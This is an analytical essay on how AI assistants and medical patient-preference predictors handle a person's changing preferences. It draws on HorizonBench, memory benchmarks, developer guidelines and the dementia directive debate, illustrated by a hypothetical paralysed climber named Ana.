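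A natural test of legitimacy is how far Ana directed the change herself. She directed it if she looked at several courses and picked map-drawing, but not if the assistant showed her only one. The test gives a less clear answer when an earlier self tries to control a later one. At three months, Ana could have signed a contract committing all her money to five years of treatment, partly to stop herself from ever giving up. That would have been her own decision, but it would have bound a later self who might have wanted something else.

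Several causes will usually be at work, and the assistant's logs could help separate them by showing how often it suggested the map-drawing class and whether it ever passed on news about the clinic. If it mentioned the class forty times and never mentioned the clinic, Ana should see that record before she decides what to do with her 200,000 euros.

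## How current AI assistants handle changed preferences

These scoring rules help only if the assistant has noticed that Ana has changed. She may mention the fall, the hospital and the new flat in hundreds of messages without saying that she now wants something different. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can work out what a person wants now from a history like that.

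### Six months with a simulated user

Real conversations don't come with a record of what the person wanted each day, so it's hard to check a model's guess. Li and colleagues therefore built a generator that first sets what a simulated user wants and when that changes, then has a language model write six months of conversations to match. The average history is about as long as a 400-page book.

Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences. When it does, a language model invents the event and new values for two to five linked preferences. The user tells the assistant about the event but not about the new preferences, although the user sometimes expresses them in later conversations.

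One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, owns a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she tells the assistant that she finds stories comforting. Then her restaurant has a fire, the community rebuilds it, and she wins a national award. By the end of November, the generator has switched her preference to step-by-step plans. In December, nervous about a radio debate the next day, she asks for a confidence boost, and the model must pick the best of five replies. The correct reply gives her three steps. One wrong reply tells an uplifting story, which she would have liked in September. The other three ask reflective questions, list quick tips, or sympathise.

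The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the history. This removes questions that reveal their own answers, but it favours those where the most natural-looking reply is wrong. A model can therefore score below the 20% expected from guessing, and 10 of the 25 models tested did.

Those 25 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.2% and GPT-5 only 13.5%. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When they chose a wrong reply, it matched the old preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies.

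This lean toward the old preference is weaker than it may sound. Li and colleagues used three language models to generate the questions, and nearly all of the lean comes from the questions written by one of them, OpenAI's o3. The old preference accounted for 38.2% of errors on o3's questions, compared with 25.7% and 24.6% on the other two sets. The models also averaged only 27.9% accuracy on preferences that had never changed, against 25.1% on those that had, so they would probably have made most of their errors on this test even if the preferences had not changed.

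### One sentence that states the change

The evidence from newer models is stronger, though there is less of it. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon 200 of the questions about changed preferences, with different amounts of help:

| What the model could read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
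| Its own notes on those conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

With the full history, about 41% of GPT-6 Astra's errors and 53% of Gemini 4 Argon's matched the user's old preference, far more than if the errors had been spread evenly. Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help either model, so the length of the history wasn't the main problem. Adding one sentence in which the user says what she now prefers raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11.

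Part of Gemini's gain may have come from a second mention of the event, which may have led the model to give it more weight. When Li and colleagues instead added a sentence saying that the user had cleared out her email inbox after the event, Gemini's score rose by 4.6 points and GPT-6 Astra's didn't rise.

Neither of these models took the full test, and no Claude model newer than Opus 4.5 took any of it. So 52.8% is the best score among the 25 models, but it doesn't measure what the strongest current assistants can do.

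Many assistants search a person's history for passages that resemble the current question instead of rereading all of it. With keyword search, one such method, Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event slightly less often than picking at random would have. If Ana asks for ideas for a free weekend, a search for "weekend" will turn up years of climbing trips, but probably not the message where she said her wheelchair had arrived.

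These results suggest that the assistant should ask what the person wants now. A question such as "You used to spend weekends climbing. What would you like to do with them now?" could elicit the one sentence that helped both models. Even with that sentence, GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong reply about half the time.

### What planned events can tell us

Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to decide how often life events should change a simulated user's preferences. In each of seven surveys, about two weeks apart, people described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks. They picked six preferences it might affect and rated them on a seven-point scale, then rated the same six again at the next survey.

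The researchers had complete ratings for 470 events that had happened or were under way. After 17.5% of these events (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. This figure depends heavily on the threshold, and would be 45.7% with a minimum of two points and 6.6% with a minimum of four.

It also doesn't show that the events caused the shifts. Li and colleagues excluded cases where people had to cancel or postpone their plans, and didn't report how much the ratings changed in those cases. If they changed nearly as much, much of the 17.5% would be the kind of instability that Keswani and colleagues found in answers about kidney patients. The study's data include the cancelled events, so other researchers could check this.

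The participants were an unusual group. All but one were between 18 and 39, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

For someone like Ana, the bigger limitation is that people choose most of their plans, often because they expect to enjoy them. Ana didn't choose to fall, and a new restaurant or a first yoga class doesn't close off half of a person's options. The timing is also wrong. Two weeks after her accident, Ana was in hospital with an infection, and a 13-week study would have ended at about the time she asked for the clinic, so it would have recorded her grief but not the maps.

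The study is more useful as a warning against assuming too much change. In the events that counted as a shift, an average of 2.6 of the six ratings changed. A given preference therefore shifted only about 8% of the time (0.175 × 2.6 / 6), even though people had picked preferences they thought the event might affect. The rate after a spinal cord injury is probably higher, but it cannot be estimated from this study. An assistant that wiped Ana's profile after every big event would mostly delete preferences she still held.

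### When the newest preference is the wrong guide

HorizonBench counts the current preference as correct in every question. This is reasonable for its subject matter, since about three-quarters of the simulated conversations are meant to be emotional support, joint storytelling or romance, and the questions mostly concern how the assistant should talk. If Mei Ling used to like stories but now wants plans, her old preference is no reason for the assistant to tell her a story.

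Trusting a person's newest preference is less safe for larger decisions. In her second week in hospital, Ana's newest preference was to sell her flat, but she was delirious. At three months, it was to avoid the plans for her house, though she may have wanted to be able to face them.

She might also have chosen in advance to limit her later decisions. Suppose that at 38 she tells the assistant to keep 50,000 euros in reserve and to argue with her if she ever tries to spend it. A year later, after one very good week, she asks it to put everything into the business. An assistant trained to treat the latest wish as a replacement for all earlier ones would move the money without objecting. It should first argue against the move, as she asked, and then let her decide.

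Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, test something that HorizonBench doesn't, which is whether an assistant stops using information that the user has withdrawn. Their benchmark, Memora, gives each answer a score of

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{MPA} - \lambda(1-\mathrm{FAA})\bigr)$$

MPA is the share of required facts that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. The weight λ is the share of checked facts that are outdated. If a question has three required facts and one outdated one, λ is 0.25, so an answer that includes all four facts would score 0.75 instead of 1.

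Uddin and colleagues found that four language models and six memory systems often reused information that was no longer valid. Penalizing this makes sense if Ana has asked the assistant to forget a former partner. But the same penalty could also apply to a useful reminder, such as "You wanted the clinic very much five years ago. Is there anything about that you'd still like to consider?"

A better arrangement is to keep the old preference but change what the assistant may use it for. In *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for managing the memories of AI agents, an outdated memory may no longer support current decisions but still be valid as a historical record. The assistant could keep "wants the clinic above all else" as a dated record. It wouldn't book anything based on that record, but could still use it to answer her if she asked what she had been hoping for.

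### Reading too much into an injury

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and decide that Ana has changed when she hasn't. HorizonBench somewhat encourages this because it rewards a model for inferring a new preference from an event. The correct answers come from a language model's prediction of how the event would affect someone.

Li and colleagues checked these answers by showing three people the old preference and what the user had said about the event. A majority picked the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases, which shows that the answers match what onlookers expect. Those expectations may be a decent guide after a promotion or an award, but outsiders are often wrong about disability. A model trained on such questions could learn that a newly paralysed person wants gentle hobbies and constant encouragement, when Ana wants a handcycle and the same blunt answers as before.

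Some evidence suggests that models answer differently when they know about a disability. *AccessEval* (2025) compared answers to queries with and without a mention of disability. For five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mentioning a disability made the tone more negative in 51–59% of queries and lowered a measure of how the answer portrays people in 56–58%. These shifts are modest, since we would expect about 50% if the mention made no difference and no scores tied. A negative tone isn't always a stereotype, because an honest answer about wheelchair access may have to mention steps and broken lifts. Larger models made fewer factual errors but weren't reliably better on tone or stereotyping. All of these models are now old.

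For *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four people with disabilities judged 525 pairs of prompts and model answers. The paper reports that standard safety tests catch overt failures but miss subtler harms, which people with the relevant experience can recognise. The rate of harmful answers also varied sharply with the type of disability, so a model that answers questions about deafness well could still answer Ana's badly.

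Neither study tests whether an assistant that has detailed information about someone changes its estimate of her preferences because of an injury. Developers could test this by giving a model two copies of Ana's records, one ending with the fall and the other with a move to a new city, and asking each time for a film recommendation, a news summary and a present for her sister. If the model recommends an inspiring story about overcoming disability only after the fall, it has inferred her taste in films from her injury. Suggesting a cinema with level access would be a sensible inference about which cinemas she can use.

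People don't always want an assistant to use what it remembers about them, even when the memory is accurate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair used what the model remembered about them and the other didn't. People preferred the answer that used memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. When the researchers told the model to work in personal details wherever possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had picked pairs in which memory made a large difference, so these results don't describe ordinary use. Still, Ana might not want to hear about her spine when she asks for a soup recipe.

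### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and behaviour the company wants. It asks Claude to pay attention to a user's immediate desires, the deeper goals behind her request and the standards she hasn't stated. It also asks Claude to respect her right to make decisions about her own life, and to give weight to her "long-term flourishing" without being paternalistic or dishonest.

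These can conflict, and under the constitution Claude should balance them instead of ranking them. In its example on autonomy, a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can say so, but should then try to fix it the user's way. If Claude were Ana's assistant at three months, it would presumably question the brochure's 40% figure, tell her that many people feel differently a few years after an injury, and send the form if she still wanted to go.

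OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its passage on this problem at length. The Spec warns against a model that aims only for immediate approval and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked or to more time to think. The Spec's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model can raise such points and help her reflect, but it mustn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

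Under the Spec, therefore, reflective endorsement gives an assistant a reason to speak to the user but not permission to act for her. At three months, an assistant might have correctly predicted that Ana would turn the clinic down at 39. It could have told her this and suggested waiting, but it could not have left the form unsent without telling her.

So the two documents seem to lead to the same action in Ana's case. They may differ more over when a model should keep raising a concern. Suppose Ana has read everything about her failing shoulder, thought about it for a month and decided to go on drawing ten hours a day. She has already done the reflecting that the Spec wants to encourage, but the constitution's concern for long-term flourishing gives Claude some reason to mention the shoulder again in the spring. The difference is small, because the Spec also asks models to act with care for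 the people affected, and the constitution rules out paternalistic nagging.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email is an easy case because most people who calm down are glad they didn't send it, so it hardly matters who reflects or when. It doesn't show a model what to do about Ana, whose earlier and later selves might still disagree after calm reflection. In practice, the Spec would probably have the model put the considerations to Ana as she is now and let her decide.

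The revised Spec also has a new subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what someone prefers, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model should use the history but not overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of a request. That would count against suggesting another climbing trip because Ana used to take them, or leaving the mountains out of every suggestion because she was injured there.

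Both documents describe the developers' aims. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI says that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the revision. The HorizonBench results point to one likely obstacle, which is that a model can't check whether an old preference still holds unless it detects an event that puts the preference in doubt.

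A developer could reduce this problem with current models. The assistant could show Ana a short list of what it believes she wants, with the date and source of each entry, and ask her to correct it a few times a year and after any major event. Unlike doctors who use a patient preference predictor, a tool that estimates what an unconscious patient would choose, the assistant can check its estimates with the person. Ana may need only a minute to cross out "likes climbing holidays" and write in what she wants instead.

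## When the person can no longer be asked

Ana can correct her assistant because she can still make decisions after her injury. A severe brain injury or advanced dementia can take that ability away, and then someone else has to choose for the patient. The usual guide is *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as the patient would if she were able to. Some people prepare by writing an *advance directive*, which states which treatments they would accept if they lost the ability to decide. But a directive records earlier preferences, and the illness that brings it into force may also change what the person wants.

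### Margo's directive

In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease, whom he called Margo. She painted much the same picture repeatedly and lost her place in her mystery novels, yet Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that years earlier, while competent, Margo had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

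Dworkin distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a sandwich or a painting class, from *critical interests*, which come from a person's convictions about what makes her life as a whole good. Margo still has experiential interests, and antibiotics would serve them. She can no longer form convictions about her whole life, but Dworkin thinks her earlier ones still count. In his view, we respect people's autonomy so that they can shape their lives according to their own character. Margo has lost that ability, so her directive remains in force. Dworkin allows that there may be good reasons to treat her anyway, but holds that treatment would violate her autonomy.

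This argument depends on her incapacity. Dworkin also considers a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions but later, while still competent, pleads for one, and he concludes that the plea overrides the refusal. By the same reasoning, Ana at 39 can overrule what she wrote at 33.

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people take life as it comes, with no settled view of how the whole of it should go. People who sign directives may also know little about dementia. A competent patient can revise her choice as she learns what an illness is like, but Margo could not. Dresser also questions whether Margo is still the same person as the woman who signed. She would base the decision mainly on what Margo can enjoy or suffer now, which favours giving her the antibiotics.

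In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that both sides underestimate some people with dementia. Someone who can no longer plan or remember last week can still value things, meaning that she thinks it would be a mistake not to care about them, or that her self-respect depends on them. One of Jaworska's examples is Dr B, a man with Alzheimer's who was proud of helping with a scientific project and looked down on the simple activities at his day centre. Jaworska thinks such a person's present values should guide his care, even if other people have to work out how to act on them.

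Jaworska's view protects Margo only if painting matters to her and isn't just pleasant, which isn't clear from Firlik's description. The three views require different data. An assistant that followed Dworkin would search Margo's old records, while one that followed Dresser would track her pain, sleep and enjoyment. One that followed Jaworska would have to notice when she is proud or ashamed, which is much harder to log.

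### Predicting what the patient would have said

Most people never write a directive, and the relatives who decide for them often guess wrong. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite a review in which these surrogates misjudged the patient's wishes in about a third of hypothetical cases. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a detailed proposal for a *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey the public about which treatments they would want in various situations, and work out how the answers vary with traits such as age, religion and education. For an unconscious patient, the predictor would report what similar people tend to want.

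Critics objected that what similar people want isn't the patient's own reason for anything. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, therefore proposed a personalised version, known as the P4. It would be a language model that developers fine-tune, or train further, on material by or about one patient. They suggest several kinds of input:

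- what she has written, such as emails and social media posts, along with past treatment decisions from her health records;
- her answers, while competent, to questions about hypothetical treatments;
- her choices in specially designed experiments, possibly presented as games, that make her trade one thing against another;
- what her relatives say about her wishes after she has lost capacity.

Developers could give the medical material more influence by training the model on it more times. The model would predict which treatment Ana would choose and how she would want others to make the decision, such as how much say her family should have. It would also estimate how certain she is and how strongly she feels. Her ten years of messages and logs are close to the ideal input.

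Testing such a model is difficult because the patient can't confirm its answer. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, April 2026), a reply to critics, suggests giving competent people hypothetical cases and checking whether the model predicts their answers better than their relatives do. Where possible, researchers would also study people about to lose capacity, comparing predictions made from older data with what those people said shortly before losing it and, if they recovered, afterwards. Earp and colleagues had not yet completed or tested a prototype.

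### What the first prototype predicted

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built a simpler predictor, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a long-running survey of older Europeans to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used data that hospitals are likely to have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences.

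All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points across five rounds in which the researchers trained on four-fifths of the data and tested on the rest. This roughly matches or slightly exceeds typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy.

The prototype may be only slightly more accurate than a very crude method. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, which draws on the same survey programme, reports that 65.2% of respondents wanted CPR, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right about 65% of the time in that sample. The prototype's advantage over such a program could be only about five percentage points, although this estimate is uncertain because the two samples may differ.

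The same research found that only 9.3% of respondents knew roughly how likely a 70-year-old is to survive CPR given outside a hospital, and that people who overestimated the odds were more likely to want it. A model that perfectly predicts respondents' answers will reproduce their mistakes. The assistant faced a similar problem when Ana believed the clinic's 40% figure, but there it could correct her and ask again.

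The prototype also isn't the language model of a single person that Earp and colleagues have in mind. A later study, *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, used a language model, GPT-4. The researchers created 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. They gave GPT-4 each patient's choices on 28 treatment questions and had it predict 20 others. All the choices came from the same set of answers, so the study can test whether a model picks up a pattern in someone's choices, but not whether it can tell that the person has changed.

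Earp and colleagues also point to a study outside medicine in which language models were given interviews with 1,052 people and answered a survey on their behalf. The models matched people's answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. Two weeks is far too short for a change like Ana's.

### Whose answer counts as correct

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into the question of what the patient would have decided in the current circumstances and the moral claim that others ought to decide the same way. A better predictor helps only with the question. That question is ambiguous when the circumstances would change the person. "What would Ana choose?" could refer to Ana on the day she learns she is paralysed or to Ana after five years of living with paralysis.

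Earp and colleagues choose the earlier self. They say they aim to match care to the preferences and values the patient held when she was last autonomous.

Suppose that Ana's fall had also left her in a coma on a ventilator, and her doctors expected her to survive with permanent paralysis. A model trained on her ten years of records might predict that she would refuse further treatment. That prediction might match what she would have said at 33, and so pass the usual test, which compares predictions with what healthy people say about hypothetical cases. But in the life she went on to have, she rates herself at 8 and is starting a business.

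The two standards can give the same predictor very different scores. Suppose researchers ask 100 healthy climbers whether doctors should keep them alive after such an injury. Sixty say no and forty say yes, and the predictor gets every answer right. Now suppose all 100 have the injury, receive treatment anyway and adapt, and that 45 of the sixty and 36 of the forty are later glad to be alive. The predictions match the later views of only 15 + 36 = 51 people. These numbers are invented, but healthy people tend to expect life with a disability to be worse than disabled people report.

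Dax Cowart would object that a patient's being glad later doesn't prove the doctors were entitled to treat. That is a fair objection to using later gladness as the target instead of the patient's earlier answer, but the earlier answer still isn't a forecast of what the patient will come to want. If Ana's doctors expected her to wake up, they could avoid much of the problem by keeping her alive, asking her, and giving her time to answer, an option Margo's doctors don't have.

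### How stable end-of-life wishes are

The choice of target would matter less if people's wishes rarely changed. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that had asked patients about end-of-life care more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were generally more stable among hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients than among older adults without serious illness. They also tended to be more stable among people with more education and people who had already taken part in *advance care planning*, in which patients discuss their future care. Refusals of treatment tended to be more stable than requests for it.

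Healthier people's answers seem to be the least settled, which is a problem for a predictor that learns from surveys of the general public. But Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent relationship between changes in health and changes in preferences across the nine studies that looked for one. That counts against assuming that illness always changes what people want.

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), a newer review of 25 studies with 5,711 patients, is less reassuring. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Among the better-quality studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions.

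Part of that could be noise. Suppose someone's real preference never changes, but she gives the opposite answer one time in ten. She has an 18% chance of seeming to change if researchers ask her twice and a 41% chance if they ask five times, an average rise of nearly 8 points per extra round. Noise doesn't as easily explain the other patterns that Murali and colleagues report. In individual studies, changes were associated with hopelessness, depression, distress or misunderstanding the prognosis. In one, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment.

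Stability also depends on which preference researchers ask about. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for about six months. Their ratings of the importance of comfort were stable in 86% of cases, but their ratings of the importance of extending life were stable in only 61%. When a doctor has to decide about a ventilator, the preference about extending life matters most. In a Spanish study, *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment*, 86% of patients kept the same preferences. Additional illness or the death of a relative affected stability, but a hospital stay did not.

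All of this evidence comes from people who could still answer questions, so it can't show whether someone in Margo's position has changed her mind, or whether she still has a view on the subject at all. Most of it also concerns the last years of life, not the decades that a paralysed 34-year-old may have ahead of her.

### Old statements and future people

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026), Beatrice Marchegiani argues that the P4 would handle time badly even as a record of the past, because fine-tuning turns everything a person wrote into statistical patterns and loses when they wrote it, to whom, and whether they were joking. The model would be trained on Ana's message about spending everything to walk again, with no sign that she had just heard about an acquaintance's broken back.

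Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would find the patient's relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted by whether they favor or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would then judge how much each one matters. If there are no relevant statements, the tool would have nothing to show, whereas a P4 would still produce a fluent answer from what other people tend to say.

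Developers could reduce the problem by including the date and recipient in each training text, though this wouldn't guarantee that the model gave them proper weight. Earp and colleagues also suggest that a P4 could give reasons, such as an email from a particular day, for people to check. Marchegiani's tool would show them the actual email. But neither that email nor any other statement from before the injury can show whether Ana would think the same way after living with paralysis.

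Clinicians have raised a related complaint. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) note that no hospital has adopted a predictor in the 18 years since the first proposal. They blame a design that copies advance directives by computing a few general preferences and applying them in every setting, regardless of timing or the people around the patient. For severe brain injuries, they propose building tools that support each decision as it arises.

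In their April reply, Earp and colleagues answer critics who say that patients predict their own future preferences poorly. They argue that we should compare a P4 with the relatives we rely on now, who have the same problem, and that the objection, taken to its limit, would also invalidate advance directives. This is a good defence against anyone who wants to keep directives and reject predictors, but it has no force against Dresser, who doubts the authority of directives in cases like Margo's for much the same reason.

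They also acknowledge that a patient who recovers may say something different from what she would have said before, particularly after a transformative experience. They treat this mainly as an obstacle to checking the prediction. But if Ana woke up and said she was glad to be alive, her answer would matter because it was hers, whether or not it matched what she would have said at 33.

Two of the P4's proponents, Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu, went further two months later in a paper they co-wrote, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026). The paper accepts that a model may capture a patient's preferences about future conditions but not "the preferences of the future person", and replies that any human prediction has this limitation too. It concludes that a prediction should be one part of the decision, and that doctors should also consider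 adaptation and the patient's future well-being, especially when the model predicts that she would refuse life-sustaining treatment.

This asymmetry is sensible because a wrong refusal is usually irreversible. But it departs from strict substituted judgment in the cases where the earlier and later selves are most likely to disagree, and the paper offers no rule for how much weight to give each. The paper also cites Auriemma and colleagues as showing that about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably, although they judged the studies too different to combine into a single estimate.

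### What gives a prediction authority

Even a perfectly accurate prediction might lack the authority of a directive. Funer and Hempeler cite the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who say that a directive is an act and not just evidence of what someone would choose. Ana makes a decision when she signs a refusal, but no one has made one if a model only infers from her emails that she would refuse. Funer and Hempeler therefore rank explicit wishes above predicted ones, and predicted wishes above a general judgement of the patient's best interests.

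Earp and colleagues accept that a recent directive that covers the patient's situation would be ideal, but reply that decades of campaigns have failed to get most people to write one. They intend the P4 for the many patients who haven't, and say it should inform relatives and doctors, who would remain responsible for the decision.

The philosopher Ben Schwan asks whether the model should predict the choice the patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues pick her values. A patient who always refused injections because she was terrified of needles wouldn't want doctors to withhold a drip once she was unconscious. This seems right, but it undermines their own test, which compares the model's predictions with what people say they would choose. That comparison can't show that the model has found the deeper values behind a choice, especially when people's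 choices and values differ. Predicting values also gives whoever builds the model some power to decide which of Ana's wishes came from fear and which from conviction.

### Approving the prediction in advance

A prediction can gain authority if the person sees it while she can still change it. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style that a P4 could fill in a draft directive for the person to approve or edit, with her family's help if she wanted it. Other commentators have proposed a similar "P4-Assisted Living Will".

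This would largely meet Funer and Hempeler's objection, because approving a draft is a decision if the person has thought it through. It would also let Ana correct a model that had misread a joke or relied on an old email. The main danger is that people sign whatever the software puts in front of them. A fluent draft in Ana's own style could be particularly easy to accept, so the assistant might do better to ask for her answer before showing its prediction.

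Many people seem open to some help of this kind. In a survey of 1,169 people reported in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025), 78.9% would want a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide. This doesn't show that they would want it to settle disagreements between their earlier and later selves.

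Approval doesn't remove those disagreements either, because the person who approves the draft is still the earlier self. But she can say how she wants them handled. At 39, Ana could tell her assistant whether a later, contented Ana with dementia should receive antibiotics even if her directive refuses them. She could also set a waiting period after any new disability before anyone acts on a refusal of treatment, and name a friend to judge whether she still values her life. Because she was once wrong about what paralysis would be like, she might well choose treatment for the later Ana. If she refused it instead, Dworkin would follow her instruction, but Dresser would still want someone to check how the later Ana was doing.
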